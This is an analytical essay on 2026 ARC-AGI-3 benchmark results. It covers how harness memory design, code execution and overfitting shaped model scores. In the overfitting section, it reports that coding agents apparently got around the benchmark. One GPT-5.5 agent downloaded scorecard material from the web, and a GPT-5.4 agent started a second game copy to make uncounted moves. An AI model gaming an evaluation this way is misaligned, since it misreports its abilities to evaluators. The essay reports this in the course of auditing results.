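Models did much of ARC Prize's analysis, and models are not very good at finding where a long run went wrong. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five recent OpenAI and Anthropic models transcripts of failed tasks and asked which step caused the failure. The models were right 43% to 52% of the time on transcripts averaging nine steps, but only 25% to 39% of the time on those averaging 29. All five were newer than the two models in ARC Prize's study, where runs could last hundreds of steps.

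ARC Prize's coding agents had an easier task in one respect, since they could compare each trace with a written strategy. A person also checked the results, but ARC Prize doesn't report how many findings were checked or how many were wrong. Liu and colleagues also used a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of their annotation. They reviewed 100 of its judgements about when a player had recognised a mechanic and found that 97 were correct. A similar figure for the replay study would make its claim about the most common pattern easier to assess.

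A trace can leave out much of the reasoning that produced a move, as GPT-6 Astra's September runs show. With the Provider Adapter harness, the model finished all 25 public games, but Liu and colleagues found evidence of recognition in its published records for only 41% of the mechanics it met. With the Standard harness, it finished 12 games, and they found such evidence for 78% of the mechanics. As they point out, a lack of evidence doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge.

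This matters most for ARC Prize's claims about what the models failed to think. When Opus wrote that clicking would fill a target and then clicked on targets, its words and moves supported each other. But the claim that Opus never connected rotating the bucket with dipping it rests partly on Opus not having written that connection down. Opus didn't finish a level, which is consistent with the claim, but it might also have made the connection and failed to carry it out, or lost it a few turns later.

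### From where play failed to why

Replays can show where play went wrong, but finding out why requires changing something and running the game again. In ka59, for example, Opus 4.7 won a level while misunderstanding how clicking worked and then got stuck on the next, which no score would have shown.

*FALAT* (2026), a paper on tracing failures in the records of AI agents, calls an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. ARC Prize could have tested this in ka59 by telling Opus at the start of level 2 that clicking doesn't teleport anything, then letting it play on. If Opus had then won, the false belief would have been decisive. If it had still failed, something else was also stopping it from winning. ARC Prize did not report a test of this kind for any of its examples.

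*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that read images, including Claude Opus 4.8, in mazes built for the study. The researchers could add or remove one mechanism at a time, such as a key and door or a switch and gate, while keeping the display, actions and scoring the same. The models solved 6 of 150 runs. They failed all 105 runs with a switch and gate, although in 38 of them the model stood on a working switch and needed only one action to open the gate. They did better with keys and doors, which take about as many actions to operate but have matching colours and are familiar from other games. So the models could reach the switches and perform the right kind of action, but they had not learned what the switches did.

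Even this design didn't fully settle the cause. In a preliminary test on 15 other mazes, under easier conditions, Guruprasad and colleagues explained in the prompt how every mechanism worked. The models solved 25 of 45 runs with the explanations and 27 without them. If ignorance of the mechanisms had been the main obstacle, the explanations should have helped a lot.

Another kind of test changes only the software around the model. Wu and colleagues let Opus 4.7 write code and gave it a complete log of what had happened. It scored 46.82% on the public games and finished 116 of the 183 levels. In March, Symbolica's system, which Banwait lists as using the older Opus 4.6, had completed all seven levels of ka59. ARC Prize therefore overstated the case when it said models "can't" anchor their observations in a world model. The replays could show only that Opus 4.7 often didn't do so under the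 Standard harness. In July 2026, OpenAI reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol's failed attempts and attributed much of the model's confusion to lost memory.

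## How losing past reasoning and observations lowered scores

A language model keeps nothing between requests. It can continue a conversation only because the software around it resends the earlier messages each time. In ARC-AGI-3 that software was the harness, so a model could use only the parts of its game history that the harness sent back. The Standard harness never returned the model's private reasoning, and in longer games it also dropped the oldest frames.

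### What the harness kept and what it dropped

On each turn, the Standard harness sends the model the prompt, the history and the newest frame. The model reasons privately, then writes a visible reply that includes an action. The harness carries out the action, adds the reply and the resulting frame to the history, and discards the private reasoning. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, a structured reply must contain exactly one action, so a model loses its reasoning after every move.

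Suppose a model playing cd82 suspects that turning the bucket changes which side gets the paint. It plans to dip the bucket, turn it, dip it again and compare the results. It replies with only the key for the first dip. On the next turn it sees the frames and the name of the key it pressed, but not the plan, so it has to work out why it dipped the bucket and may well try something else. The model could have kept the plan by writing it in its reply, but in the spring of 2026 the GPT and Gemini models mostly replied with only an action.

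OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, a method known as rolling truncation. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 frames. An action that sets off an animation can add seven frames, and if every action did so, the history would cover only six actions.

The human baselines that *VISTA* lists for the public games total 17,135 actions over 183 levels, or about 94 per level. If a model played an average level at human pace, its first actions would drop out of the history before it was halfway through. Tutorials are often much shorter. On the first level of ls20, the cutoff stopped a model after about 50 actions, so nearly the whole level could fit in the history. Truncation therefore mostly hurt models that had got past the short tutorials, while the loss of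 reasoning affected every model from its second action.

A model that loses its record of what a key does can press the key again, which uses up an action. But it can't return to a level it has finished. If it loses the frames that show how level 1 ended, it also loses its first confirmed example of a win, unless it wrote down what happened.

*When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested this difference with short artificial tasks in which a model needed a fact from much earlier. With the full history, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose the right answer in all 200 tasks. When the harness deleted the relevant turns, the model still got all 200 right if it could look the fact up again, but only 15 if it couldn't, about as many as guessing would give. Without access to the fact, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 fell from 200 to zero because it didn't guess.

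The collapse was expected, because Lencevicius designed the tasks so that the fact would disappear. The more useful result is that when the models could look again, a shorter history only made them take extra steps. In ARC-AGI-3, repeating an experiment takes extra actions, which lower the score.

### OpenAI's experiment

GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 13.3% on the public set with the Standard harness. In an experiment published on 29 July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt the harness on its Responses API, the programming interface it recommends to developers, and turned on two features it also uses in ChatGPT and Codex. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

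The first feature, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private thinking in the conversation. In the cd82 example, the model would still have its plan when the result of the first dip arrived. OpenAI observed that GPT-5.6 Sol thought more briefly about each move, because it could build on its earlier reasoning, and followed more coherent strategies. The model solved all six levels of cd82.

The other feature, compaction, replaces a long history with a condensed version instead of deleting its oldest part. A rule learned on level 1 can be kept as a sentence after the frames that revealed it are gone. Compaction also shortens the history. OpenAI points out that rolling truncation keeps the history close to its limit for much of the game, and that a nearly full context window can slightly impair a model's performance.

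OpenAI described both features as improvements but published no score for either one alone, so we can't tell from its experiment how much each contributed. The rebuilt harness also measured its limit in tokens instead of characters. This probably made little difference, since most of the text is grids and OpenAI's models use about one token per cell.

The 38.3% score is not a reliable measure of how well GPT-5.6 Sol would play unfamiliar games. OpenAI was testing its own model after a disappointing official result, and the public games it used had been online for four months and might have been in the model's training data. These problems matter less for the difference between the two scores, because the same model played the same games both times. ARC Prize later found a gap in the same direction on the hidden games, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with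 the Provider Adapter harness.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public set with both features turned on. This shouldn't be compared with its official score of 7.8%, which comes from the semi-private set. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5.0, which appears to be that model's semi-private score. On the public set, Opus 5.0 scored 40.7% with the Standard harness, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

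### Which loss did more damage

The MIT paper *VISTA* also tested changes to GPT-5.6 Sol's history, in a version of the harness that showed the model pictures. With longer limits on time and actions, the model scored 51.7% on the public set. Playing in one continuous conversation, with compaction, raised the score to 65.8%, and adding two files for notes raised it to 70.1%. The 14-point gain from the continuous conversation doesn't show how much each loss mattered either, because the conversation probably preserved some of the model's reasoning as well as its observations. Truncation may also have lowered the score less here, because pictures take up much less of the history than text frames.

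Lencevicius tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games in October 2026, changing one part of ARC Prize's harness at a time. The Standard harness deleted old turns and by then included a sentence inviting the model to put notes in its reply. The second version kept that sentence but replaced old turns with a summary. The third kept the summaries but removed the sentence. The Provider Adapter harness, like the third version, used summaries without the sentence, but it also gave the model back its private reasoning.

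| Game | Standard | Summaries and notes | Summaries only | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cd82 | 6.9% | 41.1% | 13.0% | 73.0% |
| ft09 | 18.1% | 100% | 18.1% | 100% |
| r11l | 6.5% | 11.2% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| sb26 | 5.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 9.2% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 71.8% |

Summaries with notes closed 86% of the gap between the two official harnesses, although the model never got its private reasoning back. Summaries alone closed 43%. Notes may partly substitute for retained reasoning because both keep the model's conclusions in the history, where the model can use them when it writes a summary. Without either, it has little besides frames and moves to summarize.

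The exact shares are unreliable because Lencevicius counted only one run for each game and version, and scores varied widely between runs. In ft09, two runs with the Standard harness scored 58.2% and 18.1%. An earlier run with summaries only had reached 71.4% before it broke down. Counting that run instead of its replacement would raise the share of the gap closed by summaries alone from 43% to 65%. Lencevicius also chose games in which the two official harnesses had produced very different scores, so the gap is larger than it would be in a typical game.

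In the game sb26, Gemini 3.8 Flash finished all eight levels in every version that used summaries but only three with the Standard harness, so truncation seems to have been the main obstacle there. In r11l, the model cleared the first two levels in every version but never the third, although all ten human testers finished the game. It must have lacked something other than memory there.

The Standard harness may also have slowed models down. Gemini 3.8 Flash typically took 51 to 176 seconds per request with it, depending on the game, compared with 9 to 32 seconds with the Provider Adapter harness. Two of the four counted Standard runs ended when they reached a 12-hour limit. Lencevicius doesn't establish why the requests were slower, but the difference fits OpenAI's observation that a model without its earlier reasoning thinks longer before each move.

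Keeping old reasoning doesn't help with every task. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash in four kinds of conversation, and retaining its reasoning lowered the average result in three of them. In a game, retaining reasoning can preserve wrong theories as well as right ones. Opus 4.7 got stuck on level 2 of ka59 because it carried over a false belief from level 1, and a better memory might only have strengthened that belief.

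### The dispute over the fair test

ARC Prize wanted every model to play under the same conditions, so that differences in scores would come from the models. The *ARC-AGI-3* report argues that future general systems won't need outside help tailored to a new task. It also warns that even choices such as which tools a harness includes can raise a score without making the model more capable.

ARC Prize knew before launch that memory would be a problem. In its report, it called managing the history "a central challenge" and wrote that a simple rolling window of frames "quickly exhausts a model's context budget". In September 2026, ARC Prize defended the Standard harness, arguing that it provides all the information needed to solve a game and lets the model decide what to keep in its notes. ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to win under those conditions.

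Choosing what to write down is a skill worth testing, but it is difficult because the model has to predict which facts it will need later. When Lencevicius invited GPT-6 Luna to take notes in the artificial tasks, its notes contained the necessary fact in only 21.5% of cases, though the model used the fact in all of those cases.

The argument from equal conditions works better for comparing models with each other than for comparing them with people. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* says that the foundation tries to use exactly the same procedure for human and AI test-takers. But the human testers, who had no notepad, could remember their thinking from before their last move, while the models could keep notes but had no access to their earlier thinking. A person who had to play under the models' conditions would probably do much worse too.

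OpenAI argues that a test should use a model the way its developers trained it and the way people use it. OpenAI trains its models to reason in private messages that stay in the conversation, and to continue from a summary when the conversation gets too long. The company says it traced earlier low scores on another public benchmark to a generic harness that dropped these reasoning messages.

This argument has some support from outside OpenAI. Gemini 3.8 Flash sent 39 replies with no usable action in the two versions that had summaries but no retained reasoning, and none in 737 steps with the Provider Adapter harness. Lencevicius treats this as a lead rather than a finding, but it suggests that a model may play worse partly because the conversation format is unfamiliar.

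Following OpenAI's advice makes it harder to compare companies' models, because each company manages memory differently. In a reply reported by The Decoder, Chollet acknowledged that different settings created "a potential parity issue", which he considered acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost. He allowed general settings that are "available to all API users", but ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. Retained reasoning and compaction are acceptable under this rule, since OpenAI developed neither for ARC-AGI-3.

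The Decoder took Chollet's reply as a concession that the official test had disadvantaged GPT-5.6 Sol. It also asked whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If so, test conditions were unequal even between models.

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize announced that it would report scores from both harnesses from then on. It uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model performs with the memory features its provider designed for it. This is sensible as long as people don't compare scores from one harness with scores from the other. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed.

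TNW's headline also gives the harness too much credit for the higher score. The Provider Adapter harness contains no strategy for the games, and any developer can use the same features. The Standard harness also affects the score through what it leaves out. The Provider Adapter results are particularly useful for understanding why models failed because they show what the same model can do when it keeps more of what it has learned.

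### How much of the launch failure this explains

GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash all did better with more memory, so the effect isn't limited to one company. But all three are newer than the four models ARC Prize tested at launch, and the size of the effect for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT 5.4 is hard to estimate. If better memory had nearly tripled Opus 4.6's launch score, as it did GPT-5.6 Sol's public score, Opus 4.6 would still have scored below 1.5%, but if it had added the 25 points that Sol gained, Opus 4.6 would have scored about 25%. There is no good reason to prefer either calculation, because the benefit of memory depends on how much the model has learned that is worth remembering.

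The instructions about carrying context forward also changed after March. The only such guidance in the launch prompt was that the model's entire reply would carry over to the next turn. By September, the Standard harness included the instruction "Include any context you want to carry forward in your reply". Part of the rise in Standard scores between March and September could therefore have come from better instructions about notes. But the new wording wasn't enough by itself, since Claude Opus 4.8, whose result ARC Prize announced in June along with the rewording, scored only 1.4% on the semi-private set.

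The launch models' early failures also limit how much truncation can explain. They most likely failed many tutorials, and the whole history of a short tutorial could fit within the limit. In Opus 4.7's replay of cd82, the model had found both keys it needed by step 6, so both observations should still have been in its history when it failed to connect them. Losing its private reasoning may have made them harder to connect, but missing frames can't have caused the failure that early in the game.

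ARC Prize's published runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash on the 25 public games fit this account. According to Lencevicius, the model cleared 39 of the 47 first and second levels it reached with the Standard harness, and 47 of 50 with the Provider Adapter harness. From level 4 onwards, it cleared 15 of 26 with Standard and 63 of 75 with Provider Adapter. The gap is therefore wider on later levels, at 26 percentage points compared with 11, and the launch models rarely reached those levels. These counts need caution because each run ends at the first level the model fails, so they mostly reflect where the runs stopped.

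The loss of reasoning is a more likely explanation than truncation for the launch failures, especially for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If they left themselves no notes, as seems likely, they began each turn with no record of their conclusions and had to infer the rules again from the frames and moves, even on a tutorial. But having some record of earlier conclusions was evidently not enough. The Claude models seem to have left themselves more text, yet Opus 4.7 scored only 0.18% on the semi-private set, less than GPT-5.5's 0.43%.

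The closest test of how a model from that spring would do with a better memory used GPT-5.5. It scored 23.1% on the public set when Fox and colleagues let it reread a complete log of each game, without text search or code. That score is only roughly comparable with its 0.43%, but the model could evidently learn a good deal about the games when it could look back. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 reached 50.2% on the public set with a harness that also had it build a world model.

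## What changed when models could write and run code

A model that can run code can keep its game history in files, write programs to analyse it, and test a theory without making a move. The official tests don't allow this, because ARC Prize leaves code execution off by default. Independent developers did allow it, and one of their systems scored 36% on the public set on launch day. By July 2026, several had passed 98%. Most of these systems also gave the model a longer memory, more actions per level and more instructions, so code may account for only part of the increase.

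### Testing a theory without using up actions

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, described one such system in May 2026. It uses a coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run programs. The agent writes an executable world model, a Python program that predicts what the game will do, and works in a loop:

1. The system records every frame and action in files.
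2. The agent writes the rules it has inferred as a program. The program has to represent the state of the game, work out the effect of each action, draw the resulting frame and recognise a win.
3. A checking tool replays the recorded actions inside the program and compares each predicted frame with the real one, cell by cell.
4. The agent uses the program to search for a sequence of actions that wins the level.
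5. The agent plays that sequence in the real game. After each action, the software compares the new frame with the prediction and stops at the first difference.
6. The agent corrects the program, tries to simplify it and goes back to checking.

Keeping the record in files solves truncation, since the first frames of a level remain available hundreds of actions later. Writing a program also makes it harder to leave observations unconnected. Opus 4.7 never linked turning the bucket in cd82 to dipping it, but a program for the game has to compute where the paint goes after a dip. If the program ignored the bucket's direction, its prediction would be wrong the first time the player turned the bucket before dipping it.

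The replay check can catch wrong theories that have gone unnoticed by luck. Opus 4.7 believed that clicks in ka59 teleport the character. A program based on that belief would erase the character from its old position and draw it at the new one. The real frame would still show a character at the old position, so the comparison would fail there, even on a level that Opus went on to win.

Searching inside the program saves actions because RHAE counts only moves in the real game. If a level requires one exact sequence of seven key presses, with four keys to choose from, a correct program can try all 16,384 sequences in moments, and the player then needs only seven counted actions. If the program is wrong, the player can waste fewer actions by stopping as soon as the game differs from the program's prediction. A 20-move plan that goes wrong on the second move then uses two actions instead of 20.

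A program that passes the replay check can still be wrong. The check covers only what has already happened, and many programs can fit a short record but make different predictions about the next level. Rodionov's system therefore repeatedly prompts the agent to replace special cases with shared rules, on the principle that a simpler explanation is more likely to hold in new situations. Requiring an exact match can also lead the agent to waste effort on visual details that don't affect play.

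### From 36% to 99% on the public games

Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is dated 25 March, the day the benchmark launched. Symbolica's harness, Arcgentica, divides exploring, modelling, testing and planning among several specialised agents. With Claude Opus 4.6, it scored 36.08% on the public set under the original scoring. It finished seven of the 25 games and 113 of 182 levels, at a cost of $1,005. The official list has 183 levels, but Symbolica played a version of the game cn04 that had one fewer.

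Arcgentica's results were very uneven. It scored 97.6% on cn04 but 4.8% on r11l and 0.2% on bp35, where the Duke harness had also failed. Symbolica compared Arcgentica's overall score with 0.25% for Opus 4.6 alone. That figure matches the model's launch score on the semi-private set, so the comparison mixes two sets of games, but the gap is too wide for the choice of games to explain. Opus 4.6 was also released before the public games, so it can't have learned them in training.

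GPT 5.4, another of the launch models, did about as well in Rodionov's system, finishing eight of the 25 public games and scoring 41.29%. The newer GPT-5.5 finished 15 and scored 58.12%. Both used high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts, and could take up to 1,500 actions on a level. GPT 5.4 did better on ft09, though, scoring 100% to GPT-5.5's 57.8%. Rodionov warns that results can vary substantially from run to run.

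In July, Zeng and colleagues reported that their system, Schema, scored 98.98% on the public set. Schema separates deciding which objects and properties make up the game's state from working out the rules for how actions change that state. It writes these rules as a program, which it tests against the record and uses for planning.

The 98.98% score comes from up to two attempts per game. Claude Opus 4.8 played first. If it scored below 80% on a game, Claude Fable 5 played that game too, and Zeng and colleagues kept the higher score. They used the same rule for their 95.35% result with GPT-5.6 Sol, rerunning low-scoring games at a higher reasoning effort. They disclosed the rule, but it can only raise a score. If a system solved a game perfectly four times out of five and otherwise scored zero, it would average 80% on a single attempt and 96% under this rule.

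Developers reported more near-perfect results over the summer. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists self-reported scores, includes Retrodict and Tycho. Retrodict requires a model's proposed rules to reproduce the recorded history before the model can take real actions based on them. In Tycho, a model plays in one long conversation and can ask a second agent to build a tested program that simulates the game. NVIDIA (2026) reported a perfect score for AVO, its general-purpose agent system, and Bedi (2026) reported one for an agent in ARC-AGI-Arcade, a platform where agents can learn from one another's notes. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, came within 0.05 points of a perfect score.

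| System | Model | Date (2026) | Public-set score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrodict | Not listed | 19 July | 99.9% |
| Tycho | Not listed | 29 July | 100% |
| AVO | Claude Opus 5.0 | 21 August | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-Arcade | GPT-5.6 | 25 August | 100% |
| Strands Agents | Claude Opus 5.0 | Undated | 99.95% |

NVIDIA says AVO raised Opus 5.0's score from 30% to 100%. The 30% appears to be the 30.16% semi-private score in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On the public games, where AVO reached 100%, Opus 5.0 scored 40.7% with the Standard harness, so the gain was about 59 points, not 70.

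Code tools didn't guarantee a high score. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general agent harness, to play the games with memory and code execution, and this version scored 5.2% on the public set in May. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness of the same name that can store memories, write reusable skills and rewrite its own prompt. It scored 20.5% in June. The leaderboard doesn't list the models behind these two scores, so weaker models could be part of the reason the scores weren't higher.

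### Whether the program itself mattered

The successful harnesses combined many features, and their developers mostly reported a single score for the whole system. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tried to separate the features of the May system. The July study compares four versions of a simpler agent, each of which adds a requirement to the one before:

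- The written version keeps a description of the game's rules in plain language.
- The program version also has to maintain an executable world model and a planner.
- The simplified version also gets regular prompts to make its program simpler and more general.
- The checked version also has to reproduce every recorded frame exactly. It gets templates and checking tools to help.

All four versions ran in Codex, with the same access to files and Python. Agents in the written version could therefore write short scripts, but they didn't have to turn them into a lasting model of the game. An external program restarted levels after a loss and sent the standard prompts, but made no decisions about play. Rodionov ran each version with two models at two levels of reasoning effort, once on each of the 25 public games, for a total of 400 playthroughs. The agents carried nothing over from one game to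 the next.

| Model and effort | Written | Program | Simplified | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT 5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The model and its reasoning effort affected the score far more than the version did. Averaged over the four versions, the score rose from 34% with GPT 5.4 at high effort to 73% with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort. Averaged over the four settings, the checked version scored about seven points higher than the written one, and the program version scored about two points lower than the written one. Rodionov had expected larger differences, and suggests that building a simulator without a fixed format took effort away from solving the game.

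The checked version came first in every row, so it probably has an advantage, but its lead is sometimes smaller than the effect of one bad run. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, it scored only 4.76% on r11l, where the simplified version scored 100%. That one game lowered its average by almost four points, more than its lead over the written version. Rodionov attributes the failure to tunnel vision, in which an agent keeps working on one wrong idea. In a run excluded from the study for technical reasons, the checked agent took 1,008 actions on the first level of sk48, where the human baseline is 61.

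The advantage of checking also can't be attributed to the checks alone, because the version with checks received templates and a fixed program structure too. Weighted by price, it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the written version, depending on the setting.

Rodionov then tested the written and checked versions with GPT-5.6 Sol, using an updated harness. At extra high effort, the written version scored 92.34% and the checked version 98.97%. At maximum effort, they scored 95.97% and 98.77%, and both finished all 183 levels. The written version did so in 10,111 actions, 41% fewer than the human baselines' total, and used less than a third as many weighted tokens as the checked version. Rodionov therefore answers no to the question in the title, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort on the public games.

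In the July study, notes in plain language did almost as well as a formal program, which narrows the explanation of the launch failure. ARC Prize thought that models failed because they couldn't anchor their observations in a world model, and the July result suggests that they didn't need a formal program to do this. Other systems provide some support. Strands Agents builds on the Duke team's *PRO-LONG*, which lets a model search a log of its game. It cites a finding that *PRO-LONG* scored similarly to Schema and another specialised harness while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens. ARC Prize observed in September that GPT-6 Astra represented games as compact logical rules in its own shorthand.

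Every version in the study could use code, so the results don't show that code was unimportant. OpenAI got GPT-5.6 Sol to 38.3% on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction but no stated use of code. The written version scored 92% to 96%, but it had Python, files, prompts to keep a description of the rules, and up to 1,500 actions per level. Any of these could explain much of the difference. The best estimate of the effect of code alone is still the 11 points that Python added in Fox and colleagues' test of GPT-5.5.

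The study's most informative result about the launch failure may be GPT 5.4's score of 34.2% with plain-language notes at high effort. The same model had scored 0.20% on the semi-private set in the spring. If its score fell on the hidden games by the same proportion as Opus 4.8's did, it would still be about 10%, roughly 50 times its launch score. With working memory, tools and enough actions, the model could therefore play much better than it did at launch.

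### The overfitting dispute

All of these scores come from games that anyone could study. The *ARC-AGI-3* report warns about task-specific overfitting, in which someone who knows the public games builds an agent and tests it on those same games. This can happen without any intention to cheat. A developer watches an agent fail, adds a sentence to the prompt that would have helped, and runs the games again. After enough rounds, the prompt may contain much of what the agent was supposed to discover.

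Symbolica's result quickly started an argument over how specialized its harness was. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* on the forum Hacker News, the user lairv pointed out that the score didn't qualify for the official leaderboard because it used a harness, but added that the developers said the harness wasn't specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied, "It is 100% ARC-AGI-3 specific though, just read through the prompts".

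Chollet and Symbolica may have been talking about different things. Agentica, the framework underneath Arcgentica, is a general tool for running agents that Symbolica also offers for other tasks. The prompts and division of roles that Chollet objected to are in a separate package for playing ARC-AGI-3. His criticism is fair if the score is meant to measure how well Opus 4.6 handles an unfamiliar task without help. It matters less for explaining why Opus 4.6 failed at launch, because a prompt written for this type of game can still leave the model to discover each game's rules.

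Knowledge of the particular games can produce very high scores. ARC Prize put as much human intelligence as it could into a system it named the Human Intelligence Harness. The system scored 95.3% on the public set in April, when models alone scored below 1% on the hidden games. On Bedi's platform, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written while playing. A near-perfect public score therefore doesn't by itself show that a model learned the games unaided.

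Rodionov took more precautions against overfitting than most. The prompts are public and contain no rules or solutions for particular games, and every game uses the same system. But Rodionov developed the first version mostly on ls20, and later added a prompt for agents that were stuck. On a first level, this prompt includes a hint that the agent may be missing a simple visual cue. Rodionov added the prompt partly because agents had shown tunnel vision on public games, and tested it on those same games, so it falls within ARC Prize's definition of overfitting. The hint is general enough that it would probably help on hidden games too.

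Coding agents can also find answers that nobody gave them. In an early version of Rodionov's harness, a GPT-5.5 agent playing dc22 appears to have downloaded a scorecard or related material from the web. An older GPT-5.4 agent appears to have started a second copy of a game, where it could try moves that weren't counted. Rodionov discarded those versions' results, cut off general internet access, blocked second copies and removed the games' names and every mention of ARC from what the agent could see. Any high score from an agent with broad computer access needs a similar audit before it counts as evidence of learning.

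None of these measures can remove what a model may have learned about the games in training. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after the public games came out, and Rodionov acknowledges that either model could recognise a game from its frames alone. The July study therefore treats its near-perfect scores only as evidence that the public set had become too easy to show differences between the best systems. The scores for GPT 5.4 and Opus 4.6 don't have this problem and were already far above the launch scores.

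### Whether public scores flatter a system

How much to discount a public score depends partly on whether the public games are easier or harder than the others, and ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent on this. The *ARC-AGI-3* report calls the public games easier than the hidden ones, while the current testing policy calls them harder than the semi-private ones. When ARC Prize verifies an outside system, it accepts a difference of up to 15 percentage points between the system's public and semi-private scores.

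Three models have known scores on both sets with the Standard harness:

| Model | Public set | Semi-private set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 40.7% | 30.2% |

All three models did better on the public games, which agrees with the report and contradicts the policy. However, the public games were online before these models came out and may have entered their training data. That could have raised the models' scores even if the public games are harder for someone who has never seen them. ARC Prize's released human data cover only the public games, so they can't show whether those games are harder.

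A code harness's score on the public games probably overstates how well it would do on hidden ones, whether the public games are easier or just more familiar. The three gaps range from 3.5 to 10.5 points, but they come from models without code tools and with much lower scores, so they don't give a reliable correction for a system at 99%. ARC Prize hasn't verified the public-set scores on its community leaderboard.

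### The competition on hidden games

The ARC Prize 2026 competition, hosted on the data-science platform Kaggle, is a better test of whether such methods work on new games. Entrants couldn't see the games that decided the result, so they couldn't write hints for them. The winning solutions also run offline, so they can't search the web or use the commercial models behind the public-set records.

Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize, for the best open-source entry by 30 June, with a harness called The Duck. It uses Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model small enough to run locally. The model writes Python in a live session, where it can inspect the frame as a picture or text, call functions, take actions and see the results. When the conversation gets too long, the harness deletes the oldest messages and keeps the instructions and recent history. Tufa Labs kept the harness simple on purpose. According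 to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-made tools hurt the model's play and that letting it improvise worked better. This fits Rodionov's finding that a compulsory simulator didn't always help.

The second- and third-place teams didn't have their models write code. Both showed Gemma-4-31B, another open model, pictures of the game and asked it to choose its next actions, while keeping running notes. The third-place team had built extra software to generate several possible moves and choose between them, but its best run had that software turned off. ARC Prize's announcement doesn't give the three scores, so the size of The Duck's lead is unclear. The third-place author said that results on the public games had been a poor guide to results on the hidden leaderboard.

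Tufa Labs also won the final. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the team scored 72.56%, ahead of an entrant called Fields Model, and that ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December. No one has claimed the $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3. Fox and colleagues won first place in the separate competition for papers for their searchable game log.

The 72.56% is lower than the public-set records, but it is stronger evidence that overfitting doesn't fully explain what these harnesses achieved. A team could still have tuned its entry by submitting it repeatedly and watching the score, though it would learn little from a score about how any particular game works. Faisal doesn't describe the final version of Tufa Labs' system, so it is unclear how much of the improvement since June came from code, the harness or a better open model.

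## How later models came to solve the games

The best public-set scores of summer 2026 came from systems that let models write code or keep better records of the game. Scores also rose in ARC Prize's own tests of commercial models, which allowed no code. On the semi-private set with the Standard harness, the best score rose from 0.50% in the spring to 62.7% at the start of September, with nearly all of the gain after the beginning of July.

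### Scores on the hidden games from spring to November

All scores below are for the semi-private set. Most appear in *Results*, ARC Prize's running list of the models it has tested.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.6, the best launch model | 0.50% | Standard |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | Standard |
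| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5.0 | 30.16% | Standard |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% | Not stated |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
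| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% | Provider Adapter |

ARC Prize lists only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, evidently the better of the two harness scores, since it lists 99.95% for GPT-6 rather than 62.7%. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model to reach 100%, and Faisal reports that it used the Provider Adapter harness. The newest Gemini and Claude scores may well come from that harness too. No model newer than GPT-6 Astra has a score that is certain to come from the Standard harness, so the scores don't show how well the newest models play when their only memory is the recent history and their own notes.

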